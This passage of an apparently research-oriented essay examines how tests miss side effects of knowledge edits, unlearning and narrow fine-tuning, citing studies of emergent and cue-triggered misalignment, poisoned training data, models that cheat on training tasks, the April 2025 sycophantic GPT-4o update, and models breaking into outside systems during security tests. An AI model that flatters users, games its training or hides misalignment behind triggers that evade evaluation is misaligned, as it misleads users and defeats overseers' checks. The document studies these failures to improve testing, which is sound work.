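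They first tested the procedure on differences they had planted. They told one copy of a Gemini model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Hindu or a narcissist, and compared it with an uninstructed copy. They did this for 36 personas, four times each, using only prompts about other personas. In every run, at least one validated description named the planted persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups revealed it. The rate for the persona opposed to LGBTQ rights was only 10%, perhaps because the model tended to avoid playing that part. These results show that the procedure can find a strong change that affects most answers, but weight edits can be much subtler.

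Pope and colleagues then made ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B. One changed the theatre director Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana. The usual locality score averaged 0.803 after the edits. They also used 135 sets of statements about personality and values to measure how much the edits changed the model's probability of saying it agreed. The average change was about 0.015. Most people would conclude from these numbers that the edits had hardly changed the model's character.

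The free-text comparison used the same statements and validated about 41 of 135 proposed differences. The edited model often turned a statement into a questionnaire, with rating scales and diagnostic labels, where the original had replied conversationally. It was also somewhat more likely to justify deception. When given sentence openings about entertainers, it tended to recast the entertainers as political figures from Albania or the Soviet Union. The size of the change in agreement did not predict which sets of statements would show a difference in free text.

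The third intervention was a published version of Llama 2 7B that its makers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows the average number of validated differences over three runs.

| Prompts | Proposed differences | After ten ROME edits | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality and values | 135 | 41 | 0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 15 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Openings of Wikipedia sentences (BOLD) | 50 | 37.3 | 10 |

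On the personality prompts, the unlearned model was indistinguishable from the original. The BOLD prompts, many of which are biographical, ask the model to finish a sentence, such as one about an actor's career. On these prompts, the original supplied names and dates, while the unlearned model more often left blanks, asked the user to fill in the words, or wrote something vague or wrong. None of the descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. Unlearning apparently damaged the model's recall of facts about people and institutions in general, and questions about values require little such recall.

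### The scoring rule and the choice of prompts

These two cases show that a test can miss a side effect because its scoring is too narrow or because its prompts never provoke the change. After the ROME edits, the personality statements were good prompts, but scoring only "Yes" or "No" hid the change. After unlearning, scoring free-text answers didn't help until the testers also changed the prompts.

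Free text doesn't always reveal more side effects. In the unlearned model, agreement with utilitarian statements shifted by 0.089, six times the average shift after the ROME edits, but the judge could not tell the two models' written answers apart. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues found that edits looked much less successful once the models wrote freely, but they still report consistently good locality after single edits, perhaps because their locality questions were unrelated to the edits.

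*KLOD* omits a free-text test of locality, explaining that its locality score measures agreement between the two models, which marking free text against an answer key would not. That is true, but the evaluator could have compared the two models' free-text answers with each other.

The number of validated differences also depends heavily on the judge. Across all three prompt collections, the main judge validated about 88 of 200 differences after the ROME edits, while two other language models validated 42 and 50. For the unlearned model, the totals were 10, 1 and 2. The same control on false discoveries applied to each judge, so the other two are probably less sensitive. However, the evidence for the contrast between personality and biographical prompts comes mainly from one judge.

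The effect of unlearning was also small. Given a validated description, the judge rated a random answer from the original model above a random one from the unlearned model about 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The formula that Pope and colleagues use for planning implies that a tester needs about 270 answers, half from each model, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. A hundred prompts, each answered once by both models, provide only 200, and the formula assumes the tester already has the right description and the right kind of prompt.

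### Where unlearning does its damage

Benchmarks can miss much larger damage than this. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, studied four unlearning methods that had little effect on standard benchmark scores. They had a language model write harmless questions about keywords from the harmful texts that the models were supposed to forget. If a text explained how to mix chemicals into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. The original model could answer these questions, but the unlearned models' answers to 75.2% of them got the lowest grade, 1 out of 10, which usually meant an unfinished reply or gibberish.

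Ko and colleagues also trained a model to write questions that would make the unlearned model fail, including questions on unrelated subjects. Up to 98.7% of these got the lowest grade. That figure mostly measures how good the search was, not how often users would see gibberish, because the researchers kept only the questions that had done best at provoking failure. The 75.2% is more informative because those questions didn't depend on the unlearned model's behaviour, but they aren't a random sample of what users ask either.

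The evidence is mixed on whether damage fades with distance from the forgotten topic. If it always did, testers could concentrate on neighbouring topics. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that answers change most for texts whose internal vectors lie closest to the forgotten material. But *RippleBench* (2025), which measures accuracy at increasing distances in subject matter, reports that all eight methods it tested also reduced accuracy on topics far from the target. The pattern of loss depended mostly on the method and was similar across four families of models.

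These results are compatible if prompts on unrelated subjects can have similar representations inside the model. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka et al., 2025) describes earlier work that supports this, in which unlearning most affected questions worded like the forgotten ones. Making a model forget when the historian Benedetto Varchi was born could therefore change its answer to "When was Donald Trump born?", which a tester looking for related topics would probably not ask.

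### How the retained data shape the result

Most unlearning methods train on two sets of text at once. They train the model to forget the first set and to keep its behavior steady on the second, the *retained data*, often with a KL penalty. According to *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025), the retained data are typically unrelated to the material to forget. So they resemble an ordinary reference prompt set, except that the method trains on them.

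Sometimes the prompts used to check for side effects are the reference set itself. For three of the four methods that Ko and colleagues studied, the 817 questions of TruthfulQA were both the retained data and the benchmark for checking that the model had kept its harmless knowledge. In those cases, a good score is very weak evidence that the model kept any other knowledge.

Several experiments have varied the retained data. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) compares Wikipedia text with text about close neighbours of the forgotten subject. Using Wikipedia text instead of the neighbour text slightly lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge, from 0.584 to 0.564 for one method and from 0.616 to 0.603 for another. The effect was larger in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), which replaced the original retained data with questions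 from a single other field, such as social science. Most existing methods then lost around 0.15 in accuracy on the knowledge they were supposed to keep, though the paper's own method preserved that accuracy well.

The amount of retained data seems to matter less, at least for general benchmarks. *RA$^2$* (2026) cut the retained data from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25 and repeated them more often to keep the training equally long. The score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 56.6% to 56.0%. Scores on material closer to the forgotten topic changed much more, with one rising from 41.8% to 51.8% and another falling from 56.3% to 48.4%. The percentages for the score that fell are consistent with a test of only 64 questions. If the test was that small, the drop is five questions and could easily be chance.

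This method protects harmless knowledge with reference points called anchors. Cutting their number from 5,000 to 512 gave a clearer result. One score for knowledge near the forgotten topic dropped from 41.8% to 37.0%, while the MMLU score hardly changed.

The choice of what to forget also affects the reported results. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the ranking of two common methods can reverse when the experimenter removes different samples. A paper that tests one forget set against one retained set therefore provides little evidence of how the method would do on other sets. *PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes using the texts involved to predict the damage before changing the model.

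An obvious response is to find the damaged prompts and add them to the retained data. *What Should LLMs Forget* does something similar in advance by giving more weight to retained texts close to the forgotten ones. Ko and colleagues repeatedly searched for failures, added them to the retained data and unlearned again, but they kept finding new failures. A tester who reran only the prompts from the first search would have missed these.

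## Narrow fine-tuning and a released update: changes that routine tests missed

Knowledge edits and unlearning are meant to change what a model knows. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, can also change how a model behaves towards people, even when the examples cover only one narrow task.

In the best-known case, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests. Every reply in the training data contained a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" roughly means harmful or hostile to people.

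The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It was about 20% on eight questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. When the questions looked more like coding tasks, the rate rose from 20% to 65%.

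The experiment also had two control models. One was trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but the users in its training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

### What ordinary prompts would have shown

A tester who sampled one answer to each of 100 questions like those 48 would almost certainly have received at least one misaligned answer. At a rate of 6%, the chance of getting none is 0.94^100, or about 0.2%. But the tester would have had to read the answers to notice it. They would also have had to use random sampling, because greedy decoding may never produce an answer that the model gives only 6% of the time.

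KL divergence in the usual direction is a surprisingly poor detector of this kind of change. Suppose the original model never gives a misaligned answer to some question, the edited model gives one 6% of the time, and the two models are otherwise identical. The edited model then gives every normal answer 0.94 times its original probability, so the KL over a whole answer is

$$-\ln 0.94 \approx 0.062 \text{ nats}$$

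In a 200-token answer, that averages 0.0003 nats per token. Rounding differences alone produced 0.0011 in the unmodified Qwen model discussed earlier. Real fine-tuning changes many other things, so the measured KL would be higher. But the model trained on secure code would presumably have a raised KL too, so the tester couldn't tell from the KL which of the two models praises Nazis.

When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, the failure rate on TruthfulQA, a standard test of common misconceptions, rose by 19.5 percentage points. This side effect was broad enough to show up on many fixed test sets, if the answers were scored on their content.

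### Misalignment that needs a cue

Other versions of the experiment produce models that look normal on the same questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. They then asked each of the eight standard questions in two versions, one ordinary and one that mentioned fish or the sea. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's.

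They found the same pattern in several other settings. The first row below is for that single pair of questions, and the other rows are averages over all eight.

| Model and training data | Cue in the prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
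| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer as a Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Material for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |

An ordinary reference set would have shown little or no misalignment in any of these models. Even a random sample of traffic would probably have missed it. If 1 question in 1,000 mentions fishing, and 8.7% of the answers to those questions are misaligned, the fault affects about 1 answer in 11,500. A hundred random prompts would have less than a 1% chance of revealing it. The sampling limit would still be correct for that traffic, but a much larger share of answers would be misaligned in an app for anglers.

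The fourth row uses the data from one of the original controls. On GPT-4o, Dubiński and colleagues found only 0.3% misalignment even with the cue, so the original finding holds up fairly well for that model. On the newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuning on the same data produced a fault that the standard questions didn't reveal.

A tester who knows the training data can guess some of the cues, but not all of them. One dataset contains 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fit the biography of Adolf Hitler, each following a request for an unusual answer format. GPT-4.1 trained on this data normally calls itself ChatGPT, but when a prompt asks for the unusual format, it says its name is Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding an instruction to adopt an unexpected character to every training example. That mostly worked when test prompts left out the instruction.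 But some of the models gave Hitler's name again when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", an instruction a tester is unlikely to try.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar prompts also appears in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on its training tasks. Safety training on chat prompts removed the misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model used software tools to carry out tasks as an agent.

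Harmless training data can even create a trigger. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like the untrained model. When only 20% of the training examples were cheating and the rest were clean examples with a normal instruction, misalignment rose to 16% under the grading instruction but didn't change under the normal one.

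Their explanation is that when the training data contains only cheating examples, the task and the instruction always occur together, so nothing in the data links the bad behaviour to the instruction in particular. The clean examples have the same kind of task without the instruction or the bad behaviour, which makes the instruction the better predictor. This is worrying for anyone who mixes reference prompts into the training data as protection, since the model may learn to suppress the side effect only in situations that resemble those prompts.

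### When the reference set becomes a training target

A more direct form of protection is a KL penalty during training, like the one many unlearning methods apply to their retained data. Soligo and colleagues, whose work Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) discuss in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used such a penalty to try to make a model that gives bad medical advice but is otherwise normal, which was harder than they expected. Plain fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced bad answers to about 60% of medical questions, but also misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. When good advice from other fields was mixed in, the model was still broadly misaligned with only a sixth of the data being bad advice. Diluting the bad advice to one part in about 12 removed the general misalignment, but then the model gave bad medical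 advice less than 5% of the time.

The KL penalty did much better. Another language model rewrote each medical example for a different field, such as finance, and training penalised divergence on the rewritten examples. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. This result favours reference sets, because a penalty on advice in other fields also protected the model's answers to quite different questions.

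The protection was less secure than it seemed from the zero result. Some models trained with a weaker penalty also gave no misaligned answers at first, but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues multiplied the weight change by a constant. Training had already moved the weights in the harmful direction, but not far enough to affect the answers to the test questions. A stronger penalty prevented this, but when the researchers removed it and continued training on the medical data, the model became broadly misaligned. They found that broad misalignment fits the medical examples better than narrow misalignment does and needs a smaller change to the weights, so training drifts towards it unless something prevents that.

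Kaczér and colleagues tested a less resource-intensive version of the penalty, which measures KL on the new training examples themselves. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, the penalty cut general misalignment from 19.8% to 1.6% and bad medical advice from 51.7% to 35.8%. In a separate test, they swapped the meanings of the arithmetic operators and trained the model to simplify expressions under the new rules. At the three altered levels of difficulty, the model got 30 to 38% right without the penalty and 1% or less with it, so a low KL can mean that the edit had little of its intended effect.

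In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues studied what happens when protective data are scarce. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, with only about 300 examples of helpful, harmless conversation to protect it. Mixing these into the training data made the model's answers to general questions slightly worse instead of protecting them. Giving the 300 examples more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. They describe this as overfitting, in which the model fits the protective examples without keeping the broader behaviour they were supposed to represent. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off between protecting the model and learning the task.

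A toy experiment from the same work shows the problem more clearly. A small model learned to name the colour of a point from its position and an accompanying word, reaching 100% accuracy. The words came from seven categories, including foods, animals and positive emotions. When Azarbal and colleagues retrained the model to swap the colours only when the word was a positive emotion, its accuracy on the other six categories fell to zero.

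They repeated the retraining with one protected word from another category, paired with 20 points. The model gave the right colours for that word but still failed on other words in the same category. If the protected word were "pizza", a reference set made up of pizza prompts would show no errors even though the model failed on "burger".

Holding back some of the 20 points for testing probably wouldn't have exposed the failure, because all of them came with the protected word and the tester would have needed different words. More varied protective data helped. With five protected words from one category, the protection began to spread to others, though words for negative emotions, the closest in meaning to the ones being changed, benefited least. Protecting a single string of random characters also protected many other random strings.

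Low divergence on prompts used in training is therefore weak evidence of low divergence on other prompts, and correcting for the choice among candidate edits doesn't make it stronger. The same applies to methods that keep an updated model's decisions close to the original model's on listed inputs. How far the protection extends beyond those inputs has to be measured by experiment. It extended widely in Soligo and colleagues' work, but hardly at all from the single word in Azarbal and colleagues' work.

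### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

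OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested an update before releasing it. The company ran fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the update in a live comparison with the old version, and they seemed to like it. The company judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

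Some expert testers who talked to the model before release said that it "felt" slightly off, mostly in tone and style. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model because its test results were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

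OpenAI's update shows that a large collection of fixed tests can miss a change that millions of people notice within days, if none of the tests measures the behaviour that changed. It can't show that a small measured change concealed a harmful one, because OpenAI doesn't report a KL divergence for it. The KL on ordinary prompts may well have been large, since this was a broad training update, much larger than a typical weight edit.

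The user trial is the more instructive failure. Its prompts came from real users, so it didn't have the usual fault of reference sets, which is unrepresentative prompts. Better sampling would not have fixed the trial because the problem was in the scoring. People often like being agreed with, so flattery earned a thumbs-up and was counted as an improvement.

The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new training signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Similarly, two edits that show no side effects when tested separately may still cause them when a model contains both.

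OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Those tests should catch the same failure if it recurs, but a later update may fail in a different way. In September 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe.

### How often narrow training has wide effects

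People report these cases because they are striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often a narrow change goes wrong. Schreiber and Goldstein provide better evidence for one kind of training data. They trained 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and on secure code, using two random seeds for each. Every model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another language model scored the completions.

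A model counted as misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one. Two of the 12 models met this standard with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others met it with one seed. In five of the seven affected runs, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task but was not yet misaligned.

Training on reckless medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned. This is partly unsurprising, because several of the 240 openings concern safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training data. But seven of the 12 also became less truthful on TruthfulQA. Emergent misalignment doesn't always require a large model or a high-rank edit. Kaczér and colleagues cite work that produced it in models with only half a billion parameters, and according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single rank-one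 adapter, which is an edit of the form uvᵀ, can be enough.

The choice of test affects these counts as well. Schreiber and Goldstein found broad misalignment or reduced truthfulness in 15 cases, but only five of these had both. A tester who used only one of the two measures would have missed some of the damage.

Most people fine-tune on harmless data, where the risk looks much lower. Kaczér and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on good answers in four fields, and the share of misaligned answers to general questions stayed between 0 and 1.3%. However, the share of incoherent answers to the same questions rose from 1.1% to 10.7% after training on secure code, to 9.6% after good security advice and to 5.5% after good legal advice. Only medical advice caused no increase. Each figure comes from a single run, but they suggest that harmless narrow training often has wide effects,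 though ones obvious enough that almost any reference set would reveal them to someone who read the answers.

Evidence from other kinds of training is mixed. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, report broad misalignment after narrow unlearning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat on their training tasks without becoming severely misaligned. None of these studies used a random sample of the edits people actually make, so the overall rate remains unknown.

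Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning varies widely between questions. The vectors that a question produces inside the original model partly predict how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answers will be. If other side effects can be predicted in the same way, testers could choose questions likely to reveal them before making the edit.

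## Coverage: what a prompt set exercises

A tester who can pick revealing questions still has to decide when there are enough. Software engineers have studied that decision since the 1970s. A *test adequacy criterion* is their term for a rule that determines when a set of tests is thorough enough. Statement coverage, one of the simplest, requires the tests to run every line of the program at least once.

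### What an ideal criterion would guarantee

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that tests can show a program to be free of errors if the criterion behind them has two properties. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, describe them roughly like this:

- *Reliability*: all test sets that satisfy the criterion give the same verdict on the program.
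- *Validity*: for every fault in the program, some test set that satisfies the criterion reveals it.

To prove this, suppose a program passes one satisfying set but still has a fault. By validity, some other satisfying set reveals the fault. By reliability, the program should then have failed the first set too, but it passed, so it has no fault.

Reliability and validity are each of little use alone. If an edit damages only replies in Portuguese, "a hundred ordinary questions in English" is a perfectly reliable criterion, because every such set shows no damage. "Any hundred prompts" is valid, because some sets of a hundred contain Portuguese, but it is unreliable because many don't.

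No computable criterion has both properties for every program. If one did, running the tests it required would show whether any given program was correct, and no general procedure can do that. In principle, this argument doesn't apply to a language model with a limited prompt length, because the model has a finite number of possible inputs and a tester could try them all. But with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^102 different 20-token prompts. Practical criteria are therefore approximations, and satisfying one does not by itself prove anything about correctness.

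In 1986, Weyuker listed properties that any sensible criterion should have. For instance, adding tests to an adequate set should never make it inadequate, and a criterion shouldn't always require every possible input. Zhu and colleagues point out that the properties about how programs relate to each other are mostly negative. Two programs can have nearly the same text, or compute nearly the same thing, and still need different tests.

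Suppose a function returns whatever number it receives, and a programmer adds a line that makes it return 0 for 7,041. A single test with the number 5 runs every line of the original function but misses the new line's effect. Similarly, an edited model is usually close to the original in its weights and ordinary behaviour, but a prompt set that was thorough enough for the original may not be thorough enough after the edit. Weyuker also held that adequate tests of the parts don't amount to an adequate test of the whole. OpenAI had this problem when it combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial.

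### Coverage and fault detection in ordinary software

Coverage can't guarantee correctness, but it might still indicate which test sets are better. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) checked this on five large Java programs. They drew 31,000 random subsets of the developers' own tests, 1,000 at each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on). They recorded how much code each subset ran and how many small planted changes it detected.

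Part of the correlation between coverage and fault detection came from subset size, because larger subsets both run more code and catch more faults. When size was ignored, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, was between 0.81 and 0.95 for statement coverage. Among subsets of equal size, the correlation for Joda Time, a date and time library, dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage.

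They also counted only the planted changes in code that a subset had run, to separate how much code the tests reach from how well they check it. For HSQLDB, a database program, subsets with higher coverage tended to catch a smaller share of the changes they reached (correlation −0.35). Some tests ran a lot of code but checked little of it, and scoring only "Yes" and "No" after the ROME edits was a similar mistake.

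Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that low coverage can point to untested code but high coverage doesn't show that a test set is good. Their evidence has two weaknesses. They assumed that any planted change the full set of tests missed had no effect, so they excluded up to 35% of the changes in one program. Their test subsets also rarely reached very high coverage, where some earlier researchers had found a stronger relationship between coverage and effectiveness.

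Other researchers got results more favourable to coverage. Gopinath and colleagues, also in 2014, compared the complete test sets of 250 Java projects and found that statement coverage strongly predicted how many planted changes a set detected. Adding the number of tests didn't improve the prediction. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues argue that random subsets of a fixed size are a poor model of testing, because developers don't set out to write a fixed number of tests. Size and coverage also rise together, so holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection.

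They ran a different experiment on 231 real faults. Starting with no tests, they picked existing ones at random and kept each only if it ran new code. On average, these sets found the fault more often than purely random sets of the same size. However, the sets that reached full coverage missed many faults that the complete collection of tests would have caught.

The papers' titles make these results seem harder to reconcile than they are. Coverage helps a tester choose which test to add next, but it is much less useful for judging a finished set.

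### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is not very useful for a language model, because almost any prompt runs nearly all of the code, and the behaviour depends on the weights. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds some threshold on at least one test. A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number, called its activation.

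Here is an invented network with four neurons.

| Prompt | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a threshold of zero, prompt A covers neurons 1 and 3, prompt B adds neuron 2, and prompt C adds nothing, so the set covers three of the four neurons, or 75%. With a threshold of 0.5, prompt A covers only neuron 1, prompt B adds nothing, and prompt C adds neuron 3, so coverage falls to 50%. No prompt activates neurons 1 and 2 together, so the set would miss a fault that occurs only when both are active, regardless of its coverage.

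According to Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, the first study found that higher neuron coverage went with a better chance of finding wrong classifications, and other studies confirmed it. But the score depends heavily on the network and the threshold. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs gave nearly full coverage. It also reports finding unusual behaviour after coverage had reached 100%.

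Maximising neuron coverage may make a test set worse. In the 2020 paper *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test inputs designed to increase neuron coverage. The resulting sets revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and were more skewed towards particular predictions.

This work was mostly on image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on language models, the largest a 7-billion-parameter Llama. Coverage depended on the threshold here too, with the same 5,000 inputs covering 97% of the neurons in Llama 2 at a threshold of 0.25 and 37% at 0.75.

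To test whether a high coverage score means that a set reveals errors, the researchers took inputs that the models had classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had a harmless typo, such as "Htow" for "How". The other had a small change that made the model answer wrongly, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". Adding the error-causing copies raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than adding the harmless ones. The difference was clearer for plain neuron coverage at the highest threshold in models built like today's chatbots, where the error-causing copies added 4.1 points and the harmless ones added 1.9. Overall, coverage rises almost entirely because the inputs are new, whether or not they expose errors.

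The criteria were better at detecting variety, correctly ranking a set of varied texts above sets made mostly of slightly altered copies in 26 of 33 comparisons. That makes them a reasonable check for the near-duplicates that weaken a sampling limit. Scores on one criterion, based on how much the neurons' activations vary together, often fell when the researchers added inputs, which breaks Weyuker's rule that extra tests should never make a set less adequate.

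Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for failures. Their program altered texts by swapping in synonyms or changing tenses, and kept any text that increased coverage as a starting point for further changes. Random alteration produced 1,589 failures per 10,000 inputs, and the search guided by three criteria together produced 2,045, or 29% more. Using plain neuron coverage alone produced 1,604, barely more than random alteration, while using a criterion based on activations outside the range seen in training produced 1,815. Part of the gain may come from making several changes to one text, which makes an error more likely regardless of coverage.

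For language models, as for software, coverage helps modestly in searching for mistakes but does very little to show that a prompt set is adequate. However, these experiments looked for mistakes by one model, while a tester of a weight edit is looking for differences between the original model and the edited one.

Neuron coverage has a more basic fault for that purpose, which is that prompts can activate every neuron without exercising the edit. As in the null-space example, suppose a prompt gives two neurons the activations (1, 1), which is full coverage, and an edit adds u times the dot product of the activations with v = (1, −1). The dot product is zero, so the edit has no effect on that prompt, but on a prompt with activations (1, 0) it adds u.

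### Which kinds of prompt the set spans

A simpler kind of coverage is the range of topics, languages, formats and conversation lengths in the prompts, which can be checked without looking inside the model. Side effects have varied with several of these features. The damage from making a model forget Harry Potter showed mainly in biographical prompts, and some of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers when told to reply as a Python string.

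Twenty topics, ten languages, five formats and four lengths make 4,000 combinations, so a hundred prompts can cover at most 2.5% of them. Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of values, such as each topic in each language. That takes at least 200 prompts here, and it can miss a fault that appears only when three features combine, as in a long medical conversation in Portuguese.

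Zhu and colleagues describe a result by Tsoukalas and colleagues on how to divide a fixed number of tests among such groups. If no failures appear, the best division gives each group a number of tests proportional to its share of use multiplied by the severity of a failure there. Suppose medical questions are 5% of traffic and a bad answer to one is ten times as harmful as a bad answer elsewhere. The weights are then 0.5 for medical questions and 0.95 for everything else, so medical questions should get about 34 of 100 prompts instead of 5.

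If the prompts in each group are a random sample of that group and the edit changes none of them, the upper limit on the share of medical questions changed falls from 45% to 8.4%. The limit for everything else rises only from 3.1% to 4.4%. The researcher must then weight the groups by their real shares of traffic before making claims about traffic as a whole.

One prompt in a category doesn't represent the whole category, as Azarbal and colleagues' toy experiment with protected words showed. The tester's categories may also differ from the model's. Unlearning can hurt performance more on questions worded like the unlearned ones than on questions about related topics, so a complete list of topics could still miss the damage. The list should therefore include sentence patterns too.

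### How strongly the prompts exercise the edited weights

A tester who has both sets of weights can measure how strongly a token exercises the edit by computing ‖ΔWk‖, the length of the edit's direct effect on the token's vector k. This suggests a coverage measure. The proposal follows from the algebra, but it would need testing before anyone relied on it.

The raw length means little without a comparison. For a knowledge edit, a natural unit is the effect on k*, the vector for the fact that the editor meant to change:

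$$s = \max_t \frac{\|\Delta W k_t\|}{\|\Delta W k^{*}\|}$$

Here t runs over the tokens of a prompt. A score of 1 means that some token in the prompt receives as large a shift as the edited fact does. Taking the largest value matters, because an average over a long prompt could hide one strongly affected token. (Ren and colleagues average activations over tokens, which has this drawback.)

In an invented rank-one edit, only the third component of k makes a difference.

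| Prompt | Largest third component | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.1 | 1 |
| Highest-scoring reference prompt | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Unrelated text found by searching | 0.8 | 8 |

The reference set exercises this edit at no more than 2% of its intended strength, so we would expect a KL near zero on those prompts whether or not the edit is safe. We would also expect low scores on ordinary prompts for an edit made with MEMIT, because MEMIT avoids the directions that ordinary text uses.

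A low score could mean that the reference set is too narrow, or that the edit affects very little text. The tester can find out which by scoring a much larger and more varied collection. Scoring takes only one pass through the original model and a little extra multiplication, with no generated answers to read. If some texts score far above the reference prompts, they are the ones to run through both models next. If millions of random samples of traffic all score low, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the share of traffic that exercises the edit strongly.

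A large edit needs a finer measure, because a prompt may score highly by exercising only one of the directions in which the edit changes the matrix. A batch of 2,000 facts can change a matrix in up to 2,000 independent directions. The tester could use a singular value decomposition to write ΔW as a sum of rank-one pieces, then count how many pieces at least one prompt exercises. Checking for both positive and negative dot products would be sensible, since they push the output in opposite directions.

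Even complete coverage of this kind would miss a lot:

- Later layers may cancel a large shift or amplify a small one. A tiny shift can flip a near-tie between two tokens.
- When an edit changes several layers, the earlier changes alter the vectors that reach the later ones. Vectors from the original model alone then give the wrong scores.
- A prompt can score low while the model's own reply produces a vector that scores high, so the tester has to score the generated text too.
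- The score can't tell whether a change is harmful.

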